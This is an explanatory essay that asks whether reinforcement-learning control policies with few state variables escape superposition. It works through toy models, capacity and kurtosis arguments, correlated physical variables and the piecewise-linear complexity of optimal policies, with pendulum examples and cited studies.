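# Does a low-dimensional task mean less superposition in control networks?

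## The argument in three steps and the terms it uses

A control network, also called a policy or controller, is a neural network that turns observations of a system into actions, such as joint angles into motor torques or a camera image into a steering command. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for good outcomes) or by having them imitate recorded behaviour. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have worked mostly on language models. The obvious parts to inspect are the units, the individual neurons whose outputs make up a layer's activity. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, and explained this by superposition. A network may represent more properties of its input than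 it has units, in which case the properties have to share units.

Control tasks look like a way around this, because a machine has few moving parts. In the pendulum task, a standard first exercise in reinforcement learning, two state variables fix the pendulum's condition at any moment: its angle and its angular velocity. The network's input, called the observation, can differ from the state. In the version provided by Gymnasium, a library of test environments, the observation is three numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle and the angular velocity. The network outputs one number, a torque between −2 and 2, and the aim is to swing the rod upright from a random starting position. The networks that people train on such tasks have far more units than the tasks have state variables. For observations that are short lists of numbers, the software package Stable-Baselines3 defaults to two hidden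 layers of 64 units each for PPO, a popular training algorithm, and layers of 256 units for another algorithm, SAC. Even the smaller network has 32 units per layer for every state variable of the pendulum.

With that much room, why would anything need to share? The thought is natural, and it contains three separate inferences:

1. The system has few state variables, so the network represents few features.
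2. The layer has more dimensions than features, so the directions that stand for the features do not overlap.
3. The directions do not overlap, so each feature gets a unit of its own.

Any one of these steps can fail while the other two hold. A network can compute many features from two variables. Two feature directions can overlap even in a layer with far more dimensions than features. Feature directions can also be orthogonal while each is spread over many units.

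The chain is a reconstruction, and its parts are easier to find in print than the whole. A figure caption in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, comes close to the last two inferences: if features do not outnumber dimensions, their directions "can align cleanly" with the units, so that each unit responds to one feature. This makes alignment possible, not certain, and the survey also warns that units with mixed responses do not prove superposition. In reinforcement learning, the closest source for the inference from a simple task to a small number of features is *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, a small study of 24 networks that play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In it, DuPlessie proposed that there may be a "true" number of features that the game requires, but he rejected the idea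 of one unit per feature because features need not line up with units.

### Features, directions and overlap

A layer of m units produces m numbers at each moment, so its activity is a point in an m-dimensional space with one axis per unit. The number m is the layer's width. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and Elhage and colleagues model each feature as a direction in that space. If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, and there are d features in all, the layer's activity is the sum

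h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

Only this last step, from feature values to activity, is linear. The features can be complicated functions of the input, and Elhage and colleagues think they almost always are.

Two definitions of superposition are in use, and the difference matters for small tasks. Elhage and colleagues define it by counting, as having more features than dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define it by geometry and recovery. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with at least one other's, and if a single decoder (any procedure that reads feature values back out of the activity) recovers every feature to within a chosen tolerance. Under the counting definition, a layer with no more features than dimensions has no superposition, whether or not the feature directions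 overlap. Under the geometric definition, the second inference becomes a claim about what training does, which is what an interpretability researcher needs.

If a layer with m dimensions assigns nonzero directions to more than m features, at least two of those directions must overlap, because the space holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points this out. But features can also overlap when there are m or fewer of them. Suppose a pendulum policy with 64 units uses two of them to store an angle feature along (1, 0) and a velocity feature along (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. When the angle feature is 2 and the velocity feature is 1, the activity in those two units is (2.5, 0.87). Reading the angle along its own direction gives 2.5, which is 0.5 too high. This error, caused by one active feature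 when another is read, is called interference. A decoder can remove it by subtracting 0.58 times the second unit from the first, so both features remain recoverable even though they overlap, and the other 62 units carry nothing. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap vanished in small synthetic autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) once the width reached the number of features, but this may not hold for a control policy, which has to choose a torque rather than copy its input.

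The harm from overlap depends on how often features are active together. A feature is sparse if it is zero on most inputs and dense if it is nonzero on most. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two independent on/off features share a single unit. One pushes the unit up by 1, the other pushes it down by 1, and the decoder reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. The decoder errs only when both features are on, because they cancel. If each feature is on with probability p, the decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. This is about 95 per cent when each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, and zero when each is on half the time.

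The pendulum's angular velocity is dense, since it is zero only at the instants when the rod stands still. The feature "the rod is within five degrees of upright" is sparse for an untrained policy that rarely gets there, but dense for a policy that balances well, because the rod then stays in that range through most of an episode. Sparsity depends on the inputs the network receives, which a control network's own actions help determine. Most state variables are dense, and dense features often interfere with each other when they overlap. This supports the low-dimensional argument, but only if the features are the state variables.

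### Mixed units without overlapping directions

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic units don't necessarily indicate superposition, because a rotation can make units polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues use the same case to explain their definition.

If the angle feature lies along the first unit and the velocity feature along the second, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each unit is monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so they are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere. But changing either feature now changes both units, so each unit looks polysemantic when inspected on its own. For example, when the angle feature is 2 and the velocity feature is 1, the units' activities are 0.71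 and 2.12. Taking the inner product of this activity with each direction recovers 2 and 1 exactly. The two features therefore fit in two dimensions without superposition, even though neither unit is monosemantic.

The reverse implication is safer, because if features outnumber units and each feature moves at least one unit, some unit must respond to more than one feature. But this argument applies only when features outnumber units, and a control network with spare capacity is interesting precisely because it may not meet that condition.

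Published work does not always distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. *Physics Steering* (2025), a study of a network trained on simulations of physical systems, introduces polysemanticity as the theory that models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is the usual definition of superposition. Under that definition, the rotated pair would count as a contradiction. Elhage and colleagues are more careful. They list freedom from superposition and alignment with the units as separate entries in a series of progressively stricter properties of a representation, and they expect both to hold only some of the time.

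There is still reason to hope that features align with single units, because most hidden layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. This makes the unit axes special, and Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. Consider ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In the rotated code, a velocity feature of 1 with the angle feature at 0 gives (−0.71, 0.71), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). Setting both features to 0.5 also gives (0, 0.71), so the layer loses the difference between two states of the pendulum. The unrotated code would have kept it, at least for positive values. A network can often avoid this loss, since a constant offset can keep the values positive, and a layer of 64 units has plenty of spare ones to carry whatever a single unit loses. Elhage and colleagues therefore hold that it makes sense to ask whether a unit is interpretable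 only if the layer has a privileged basis, and that having one doesn't guarantee the unit is interpretable.

### What counts as a feature

So far we have treated the angle and the velocity as the features, and this is the assumption that most needs defending. Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define and worked with three possible definitions without firmly committing to any. Usage varies further in robotics. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies robot controllers built on models of images and text, starts from quantities that the researchers name in advance and can check against known values. It contrasts this with work that uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The two methods need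 not produce the same list of features, or even lists of similar length.

The strength of the low-dimensional argument depends on what counts as a feature. If a feature is an input variable, the pendulum policy has three features and 64 dimensions to represent them. The inference from few variables to few features is then trivially true, but we learn very little from it. The policy has to compute a torque from the cosine, sine and velocity rather than just copy them, and this definition leaves out the intermediate results of that computation, which the hidden layers hold.

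Suppose instead that a feature is any function of the state that the network uses. Then a state with only two variables can have any number of features. For example, dividing the ranges of angle and velocity into ten intervals each gives 100 cells. Whether the pendulum is in a given cell is a function of the state, and a crude controller could store one torque for each cell. A layer of 64 units that gave every cell its own direction would be in superposition, because it would have more features than dimensions. The features would also be sparse, since the pendulum occupies one cell at a time. Real policies may not work this way, but the idea has some support. *LpWM* (2026), a paper on world models (networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions), argues that a long enough code with one entry active at a time can approximate nonlinear controlled dynamics with purely linear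 predictions. Its trained model uses a softer version, with several entries active at once. On PushT, the harder of two control tasks, this model beat a dense counterpart by up to 57% in success rate when the predictor was of intermediate size. On the easier task, linear predictors already sufficed. This is evidence that a long sparse code can be useful for simple dynamics, but it does not show that an ordinary policy, trained only for reward, will learn one.

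On the third reading, a feature is a direction in the layer's activity, regardless of what it means to a person, and the count depends on the method used to find directions. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, so it can return at most 64 from a layer of 64 units and cannot reveal additional features even if they exist. The designer of a sparse autoencoder chooses the size of its dictionary. People who say that a pendulum policy "has only a few features" usually mean the first reading, but the methods that would test the claim use the third.

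The readings can give very different results for the same network, as an agent in a small grid world shows. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* studies a transformer that sees a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. Two yes/no variables determine the best choice: which object the agent saw first, and which way round the two objects at the end lie. The agent encodes each observation as a vector of 256 numbers, so on this count it has 128 dimensions per variable. But its input is a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 20 possible entries at each, and each entry, such as "key at this position", has its own learned vector. That makes 980 vectors in a space of 256 dimensions, though this figure overstates the crowding because training barely changed many of these vectors. Among the vectors for the objects that decide the task, the researchers found pairs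 pointing in nearly opposite directions, one for a key and one for a ball at the same position, and they described this as superposition. But a key and a ball can never occupy the same position, so each pair could also be counted as one feature, "key or ball here", with a positive and a negative value. On that count, the two vectors represent a single direction with nothing overlapping it.

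## What toy models predict when features are fewer than dimensions

Suppose a control network represents d features in a layer of m units, and d is no larger than m. The feature directions then have room to be perpendicular, and the second inference in the chain is that they will be. The best theoretical support for this inference comes from the toy model in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition. They built the model to study the case where d is larger than m, but it also clearly predicts perpendicular directions when d is no larger than m.

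### How the toy model works

The toy network only has to copy its input through a narrow layer. Each input is a list of d feature values. A feature is active with probability p, in which case it takes a random value between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The encoder turns these values into the layer's activity h by the sum given in the previous section. To read feature i back, the decoder takes the inner product of h with the same direction wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ and applies ReLU:

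f̂ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ).

The first term inside the brackets is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the squared error Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

When a layer of two dimensions has to represent five features of unequal importance, the result depends on how often the features are active. If every feature is always active, the layer represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and leaves out the other three. If each is active on 20 per cent of inputs, the layer represents four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10 per cent, it represents all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

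The reason is easiest to see without the ReLU. For that linear network, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first sum shrinks as more features get full-length directions, and the second grows as directions overlap. In a linear network, an extra feature is never worth the overlap it causes, so training keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. ReLU changes the second sum because, when only one feature is active, the output for a feature in the opposite direction is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero, the correct value. Opposite directions therefore cause errors only when both features are active at once, which is rare if the features are sparse.

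When d is no larger than m, the toy model's error is zero if and only if the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1. On inputs where every feature is positive, a perfect readout is also positive, so the ReLU has no effect and the remaining linear map must return every such input unchanged. That requires |wᵢ|² = 1 for every feature and wᵢ·wⱼ = 0 for every pair. The second inference therefore holds exactly in this model if training reaches the minimum.

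### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues compare two ways of using one unit for two independent on/off features, each on with probability p. The features can share the unit by pushing it in opposite directions, as in the previous section, or the unit can store one feature exactly while the other is always read as zero. Sharing gives the wrong value for both features when both are on, which has probability p², so its expected squared error is 2p². Dropping a feature gives a squared error of 1 whenever that feature is on, so the expected error is p. Sharing is therefore better when p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping a feature. At p = 0.8, it is 1.28 for sharing and 0.8 for dropping a feature.

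The threshold of one half assumes that the decoder guesses zero for a dropped feature. Shi and colleagues note that it can guess the feature's average instead. The error from dropping the feature then falls to p(1 − p), and the threshold moves to one third. The ReLU makes a bigger difference than the choice of guess, because a linear readout of the shared unit explains at most half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

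Elhage and colleagues trained a version of this network with graded feature values. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and p from 1 down to 0.01. Depending on these values, training drops the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or places the two features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes in their phase diagram are sharp. For a version without the constant b, Shi and colleagues report another outcome, which Tom McGrath described in a comment on the original work. If both features are dense and important, both directions can end up near 0.71 with the same sign. The unit then stores something close to the features' sum, from which neither can be recovered.

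### How much overlap a narrow layer forces

With more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and Shi and colleagues give the minimum. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared inner products, added over all ordered pairs, come to at least

d(d − m)/m.

The bound follows from putting all the inner products into a d-by-d table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in an m-dimensional space. The sum of their squares is smallest, at d²/m, when m eigenvalues each equal d/m. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. The diagonal contributes d, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least d²/m − d.

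For five features in two dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap is 7.5, which a regular pentagon attains. The minimum is zero at d = m, and for larger d the formula goes negative and sets no constraint. When features only modestly outnumber dimensions, they need to overlap very little. The crude pendulum controller of the previous section, with 100 cells and 64 units, needs a total squared overlap of at least 56.25. Spread evenly over 9,900 ordered pairs, this is an inner product of about 0.075 in magnitude per pair. Since the pendulum occupies one cell at a time, a small negative bias before the ReLU would remove the interference.

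The formula gives a minimum and doesn't predict what training will do. But random directions in a wide layer are already close to perpendicular. In 64 dimensions, their inner products are typically about 0.125, so three pendulum variables barely overlap even before training.

Whether the number of features, d, really is no larger than the number of dimensions, m, matters more than how wide the layer is. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active on each input. As they widened the layer, the network went from representing some of the features to all of them, and in their measurements it always represented more features than it had dimensions. They found that the width needed to represent every feature depends mainly on how many are active at once. A layer of several hundred units could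 therefore seem wide enough and still have extensive superposition if the network had thousands of sparse features to represent.

### Dividing a layer's dimensions among features

A feature's share of a layer can be a fraction of a dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

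where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others, one half for each member of an opposite pair, and two fifths for each corner of a pentagon. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than m. With m or fewer features, every feature can have a capacity of 1.

The toy network that Scherlis and colleagues study is a little closer to a controller than the copying network is, because it computes a single number. Its target is Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and its units square their inputs. The features divide a limited total capacity. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, which is how much a little more capacity would reduce the loss. A feature whose marginal benefit is above that level even at full capacity gets a whole dimension, and a feature whose marginal benefit is below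 it even at zero capacity gets nothing.

Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis. For a variable with mean zero, kurtosis is the mean of its fourth power divided by the square of its mean square. It is high when rare, large values account for most of the variation, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Scherlis and colleagues prove that when kurtosis is 3 or below, every feature in their network gets a full dimension or none. Above 3, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions.

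If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p). Sharing is therefore possible only when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, the kurtosis is 36, and features share over a range of importance whose upper end is 17.5 times its lower end.

This network also shows why the second and third inferences need separate arguments. Its output is the squared length of the layer's input, so rotating all the feature directions together does not change the output. Training favors making the directions perpendicular but does not favor aligning them with units.

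### Joint angles are dense, collisions are sparse

Most state variables are dense, and many also have low kurtosis. The kurtosis is 1.5 for a joint that swings like a sine wave, and for the cosine and sine of a pendulum's angle if all angles are equally common. It is 1.8 for a variable spread evenly over a symmetric range.

The theory predicts that a layer of eight units receiving twenty such angles and velocities will lose information rather than pack all twenty variables into eight dimensions. If the variables differ in importance, the layer keeps the eight most important. If they matter equally, it may keep eight mixtures of variables, because Elhage and colleagues find that nothing singles out individual features when all of them are dense. Either way, the layer behaves much like principal component analysis. This supports the low-dimensional argument, since dense variables don't need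 to share dimensions in a wide layer and gain nothing from sharing them in a narrow one.

A feature that is almost never zero can still have a high kurtosis. Suppose a pendulum's speed is about 5 during a swing-up that takes a tenth of the episode, and about 0.1 afterwards. If both directions of motion are equally common, the velocity has a kurtosis of about 10, although it is never zero. It could therefore share a dimension by the criterion of Scherlis and colleagues. Whether the velocity has this distribution depends on the policy.

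Contacts are more varied than angles. A walking robot's foot is on the ground for more than half of each stride, so "left foot down" isn't sparse. But two contacts that never occur together can share a unit even if neither is rare. A runner has at most one foot on the ground, so a unit that is +1 when the left foot is down, −1 when the right foot is down and 0 in flight stores both without error. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks also placed features that never co-occur in opposite directions when they had too few dimensions. Collisions, stumbles and obstacles that come into range are sparse, and in a narrow layer they are the most likely features to end up in superposition. A layer of 256 units has room for a few dozen such events alongside the joint variables.

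### Training toy networks with ample width

The zero-error argument applies only if training reaches the minimum. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested the toy model with 20 equally important features in 20 dimensions. After 1,500 training steps, about 8 per cent of features appeared to be in superposition when each was active on 5 per cent of inputs, compared with 82 per cent when each was active on 1 per cent. Since the features did not need to share dimensions, Bal trained the networks for longer, and after 8,000 steps all 20 features had their own dimension and the error was close to zero. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to separate.

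A control policy may balance well long before its layers converge, and it may have encountered only a few collisions by then. Its rare features could overlap in a way that looks like superposition but disappears with more training. Measuring the overlap again after further training would help show whether it is temporary.

The thresholds vary between models. In Bal's networks with 40 features in 20 dimensions, 74 per cent of features shared dimensions even though each was active on 70 per cent of inputs, well above the limits of one half and 0.6 from the simpler cases. Bal's results for features that are always active need correcting. They list every feature as having its own dimension, even with 160 features in 20 dimensions, which the limit on total capacity rules out. A feature whose direction has almost no length can score perfectly on Bal's measure, so these results probably count features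 that the network dropped as having their own dimensions. The result for 20 features in 20 dimensions still holds, because its error is near zero, which means that the network dropped no features.

It is less clear how having more hidden units than features affects individual units. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recover them. They activated one feature at a time and added up each unit's responses. They counted a unit as monosemantic if a single feature produced more than 99.9 per cent of that total. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but some had mostly polysemantic units and others had mostly monosemantic ones. In the most monosemantic network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit each,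 and five more had two.

Adding units and starting training with negative biases in the hidden layer both increased the number of monosemantic units. Even highly monosemantic networks kept about 64 units that responded to many features. Extra width therefore made monosemantic units possible on this task, but networks with more of them didn't have lower loss. More monosemantic networks did have lower loss on a second task, computing absolute values.

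It is unclear how far this applies to a pendulum policy, which receives a few dense variables directly instead of hundreds of sparse ones in compressed form. The remaining polysemantic units helped correct for that compression, so a policy may not need them. But units can also become polysemantic for other reasons, even in a layer with more units than features.

### Physical variables are correlated

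The simplest toy models use independent features, but a robot's joints move together. In one set of experiments, Elhage and colleagues made groups of features switch on and off together while their values stayed independent. The trained models represented the features in a group in perpendicular directions when there was enough room. With less room, the features were placed side by side, and with even less, they were merged. When a model had to fit three pairs of features into two dimensions, each pair had merged into a single direction once the features were active on about a quarter of inputs. State variables are nearly always active together, so this result suggests that a wide layer will tend to represent them in perpendicular directions.

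Physical variables are also correlated, and overlap between correlated features can be useful. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve features whose correlations form a ring, so that each feature correlates most strongly with its neighbours. In very narrow layers, the features' directions also formed a ring, and each feature's neighbours helped to reconstruct it. With six to ten dimensions, the network instead arranged the features in pairs with opposite directions, and with twelve the overlap disappeared.

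Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may be an exception. Prieto and colleagues show that a network can use correlations between features to reconstruct them with smaller weights. Suppose the value for a robot's right knee is always minus the value for its left. Giving each knee its own direction of length 1 produces a total squared length of 2. Putting both on one unit, with weights 0.71 and −0.71, reduces the total to 1 and still reconstructs both values correctly.

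This calculation doesn't depend on the layer being narrow, so weight decay could also make correlated variables overlap in a wide layer. Prieto and colleagues didn't test that case. They found that weight decay restored clusters of related words in an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, but it was representing 10,000 words, so it still had fewer dimensions than words. The shared code also has a weakness that matters for control. If the robot stumbles and both knees have the value 1, the unit's activity is zero and the decoder outputs zero for both knees.

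Prieto and colleagues also explain how a layer can appear to contain overlapping features when it doesn't. They trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of US cities. Its internal vectors for the cities formed a map, and a linear readout predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. When they kept only the part of the vectors encoding the two coordinates, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. When they removed that part, it fell to 22 per cent. They conclude that the network had learned two numerical features, not one overlapping feature per city.

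A pendulum policy that stores the cosine and sine of the angle would arrange its angles in a circle for the same reason. If we counted "near 10 degrees" and "near 20 degrees" as separate features, their directions would overlap almost completely, but the layer would contain only two features, the cosine and the sine, at right angles to each other.

### What the toy model leaves out

The experimenter chooses the toy model's features, so d is known from the start. Nobody has a complete list of features for a trained controller, and the zero-error argument requires one.

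The argument also relies on the decoder reading each feature along the same direction the encoder used to write it. In a policy, the next layer has its own weights, so it can correct for overlap, as the decoder did in the 60-degree example of the previous section. With separate reading weights, any d linearly independent directions allow perfect reconstruction, so the toy model's strict preference for perpendicular directions disappears. This leaves a weaker argument, that the features don't need to overlap and that in a wide layer they start out nearly perpendicular.

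The biggest difference between the toy model and a control policy is the goal of training. Training penalizes the toy model for every important feature it fails to reproduce, but it penalizes a policy only for bad actions. Near the upright position, a pendulum controller can work by setting the torque to −(10 × angle + 2 × velocity), so it needs only one unit, which stores the bracketed sum. An angle of 0.1 with no velocity and a velocity of 0.5 with no angle both set that unit to 1 and produce the same torque. The two variables then lie along a single direction, and the network can't tell them apart, even if the layer has 63 other unused units. This isn't superposition, because neither variable can be recovered. The toy model would count that as a large error, but it doesn't make the controller's actions any worse.

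## Why a few state variables can still require many features

A pendulum controller that sets the torque to −(10 × angle + 2 × velocity) needs to represent only one number, because this rule is a linear function of the state. Most control networks compute something more complicated. A policy produces an action, and many training methods add a value network, which estimates the total future reward from the current state. If the right action rises and falls many times as a single variable moves through its range, the network has to build that function from pieces, which may count as features. Whether few state variables mean few features therefore depends on the function the network computes and on memory, because a network that can't observe the whole state has to keep some of what it observed earlier.

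### One variable cut into a hundred bumps

The following example is an illustration, not a description of a trained network. Suppose the torque depends only on the pendulum's angle θ. Place 100 centres around the circle, 3.6 degrees apart. Bump i has the value 1 at its centre θᵢ and falls in a straight line to 0 at the two neighbouring centres, so it is active on 7.2 degrees, or 2 per cent of the circle. At almost every angle two neighbouring bumps are active, and their values add up to 1. If the policy attaches a torque aᵢ to each bump, its output

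torque(θ) = a₁b₁(θ) + a₂b₂(θ) + … + a₁₀₀b₁₀₀(θ)

joins 100 freely chosen torques with straight lines. The state has one dimension, but the policy uses 100 sparse functions of it.

These functions could share directions in a layer of 20 units. The bound from the previous section gives a total squared overlap of at least 400, so each pair would have an inner product of about 0.2 in magnitude if the overlap is spread evenly. Since the active bumps add up to 1, the interference on an inactive bump would be at most 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 before a ReLU would remove it, but would also make the active bumps read too low. By this count the layer is in superposition, with five features per dimension. Each unit would carry at least five bumps on average, so it could respond at five unrelated angles.

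The usual definitions of a feature don't exclude the bumps. Shi and colleagues allow a feature to be any interpretable property that assigns a number to each input, and "near 108 degrees" is such a property. Calling each bump a feature is still awkward. Unlike the features of the simplest toy models, the bumps can't vary independently, because a single angle fixes all 100 values. The number 100 is also arbitrary, since 50 wider bumps or 1,000 narrower ones would cover the same circle.

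Even an exact record of a layer's activity may not settle the count. The cosine and sine code from the previous section looks like two perpendicular features. Now give bump i the direction wᵢ = (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ). The sum of the bumps along these directions traces a polygon with 100 sides, which never departs from the circle by more than 0.0005. So nearly the same activity is also a sum of 100 sparse features whose neighbouring directions are 3.6 degrees apart. If the activity h follows the polygon, a ReLU can even read every bump back exactly:

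bᵢ = ReLU(507 (wᵢ·h − 0.998)).

The directions overlap and one decoder recovers all the values, so the 100 features in two dimensions satisfy the geometric definition of superposition. The decoding is fragile, though, because the factor of 507 is so large that an error of 0.001 in the activity can shift a bump's value by about 0.5.

Treating the bumps as one family makes more sense. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues more generally that some features share a subspace because they are related, and that a method loses this relationship if it returns them as separate directions.

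If the bumps are not features, few variables still imply few features, because the layer represents one angle. But the later inferences are harder to justify. As the angle changes, the activity in the 20-unit layer moves along a closed curve that can bend through all 20 dimensions. No single direction represents the angle, so it makes little sense to ask whether its direction overlaps with the velocity's. Each unit also still responds at several separate angles, so counting fewer features doesn't make the layer easier to interpret.

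Whether a controller needs such a layer depends on whether its task calls for a function with that much detail.

### Simple dynamics with a complicated best policy

A task with one state variable and very simple dynamics can call for far more detail than the hundred bumps provide. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed such a task. Its state s is a number from 0 up to 1, and the agent has two actions:

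f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1

f(s, 1) = (2s + 2⁻ᴴ) mod 1.

Here "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least one half, and a small penalty for taking action 1. H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. For either action, plotting the next state against the current one gives at most three straight pieces.

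Binary notation shows why the best policy is complicated. Both actions double the state, which moves its binary digits one place to the left, and action 1 also adds a 1 in place H. Apart from the fee for action 1, the reward depends only on the first digit after the point. If γ = 0.75, then H = 4. From s = 0.375, which is 0.01100 in binary, action 0 leads to 0.1100 and action 1 leads to 0.1101. Three steps later, the extra 1 reaches the first place and earns a reward that outweighs the fee. If the fifth digit of s were already 1, action 0 would lead to that reward without the fee.

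The optimal policy therefore takes action 1 exactly when binary digit H + 1 of the state s is 0. That digit alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases, so the policy divides the range into 2ᴴ⁺¹ intervals, which is 32 for γ = 0.75 and 2,048 for γ = 0.9. The optimal value function is a fractal with no derivative anywhere.

Dong and colleagues prove that even a near-optimal policy needs many pieces. For a horizon H, any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92 per cent of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces of order exp(cH)/H or more, for some constant c above zero. A network with one input and one hidden layer of n ReLU units can produce at most n + 1 pieces. The width of a fixed-depth network must therefore grow exponentially with the horizon.

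Adding depth raises the limit on the number of pieces to (n + 1)ᴸ for a network with L hidden layers of n units. A deep network could find the required digit by doubling the state and dropping the whole-number part, repeating this H times, and then checking whether the result is below one half. It would use steep ramps in place of the jumps and carry one number from stage to stage. So a policy can have thousands of pieces without any layer having thousands of features.

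Model predictive control is a more practical example. It chooses each action by optimizing a sequence of future actions under constraints. In explicit model predictive control, engineers compute the policy in advance as a piecewise linear function of the state. *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (2020) notes that the number of regions in this function can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. But *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves that narrow ReLU networks can represent these policies exactly if they are deep enough. For a system with two state variables and one action, two such networks of width 3 suffice. The usual policy network has only two hidden layers, so it would have to represent a function with many regions mostly through width.

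Dong and colleagues also checked whether their construction was unusual. They generated 1,000 random one-variable systems whose dynamics had at most four linear pieces, and computed the best policies over ten steps. In 8.6 per cent of these systems, the policy had more than 100 pieces. When they generated dynamics with more fluctuation, 68.7 per cent of the policies had more than 1,000 pieces.

Networks were hard to train on such systems. In one of them, the best policy had 765 pieces and the optimal value function about 40,000. Dong and colleagues trained value networks with up to 16,384 hidden units using DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. None came close to the optimal reward, even after a million trajectories. The agent did come close when it also searched three steps ahead with a learned model of the dynamics.

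Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of expressive power, which may be only part of the explanation. A hidden layer of 16,384 units can produce up to 16,385 pieces, too few to match the value function exactly but more than enough for the policy. Networks also learn smooth functions more easily than rapidly oscillating ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this bias as a reason not to use a repeatedly folded function as the policy an agent must learn.

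Dong and colleagues, however, looked for a realistic task whose optimal value function was too complex for a large network, and found none. They tried a simulated humanoid with varying goals, a robot hand that turns a cube, and several robot-arm tasks. With enough training data, ordinary networks matched the best known performance on all of them. Large networks did well without planning ahead, but this doesn't prove that the optimal policies are simple, since nobody knows the optimum for these tasks.

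### How complicated trained policies are

An interpretability researcher studies the policy that training produced, which may be much simpler than the best one. A natural measure of a ReLU policy's complexity is its number of linear regions. A linear region is a set of inputs that share a pattern of active units, and within it the output before any final nonlinearity is a linear function of the observation. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) notes that far fewer can occur in practice, but that even very small networks still have a great many regions.

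A policy visits only some of its network's linear regions. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted how often policies cross from one region to another as they act. They trained 18 network designs, each with 32 to 192 hidden units, on four simulated bodies that run, walk or swim. They then drew a straight line from each state to the next and counted the region boundaries it crossed. They expected training to pack more regions into the parts of the state space that the policy visits often, which would allow finer control there.

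Along trajectories of the finished policy, the number of boundary crossings was only about 50 per cent higher at the end of training than at the start. Trajectories of random actions had a similar density of boundaries. The number of crossings grew roughly in proportion to the number of units. Once Cohan and colleagues divided by the number of units and the length of the trajectory, all the designs agreed to within about 30 per cent on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. The value networks for HalfCheetah developed in much the same way. The runner also kept returning to regions it had already visited, because its gait repeats.

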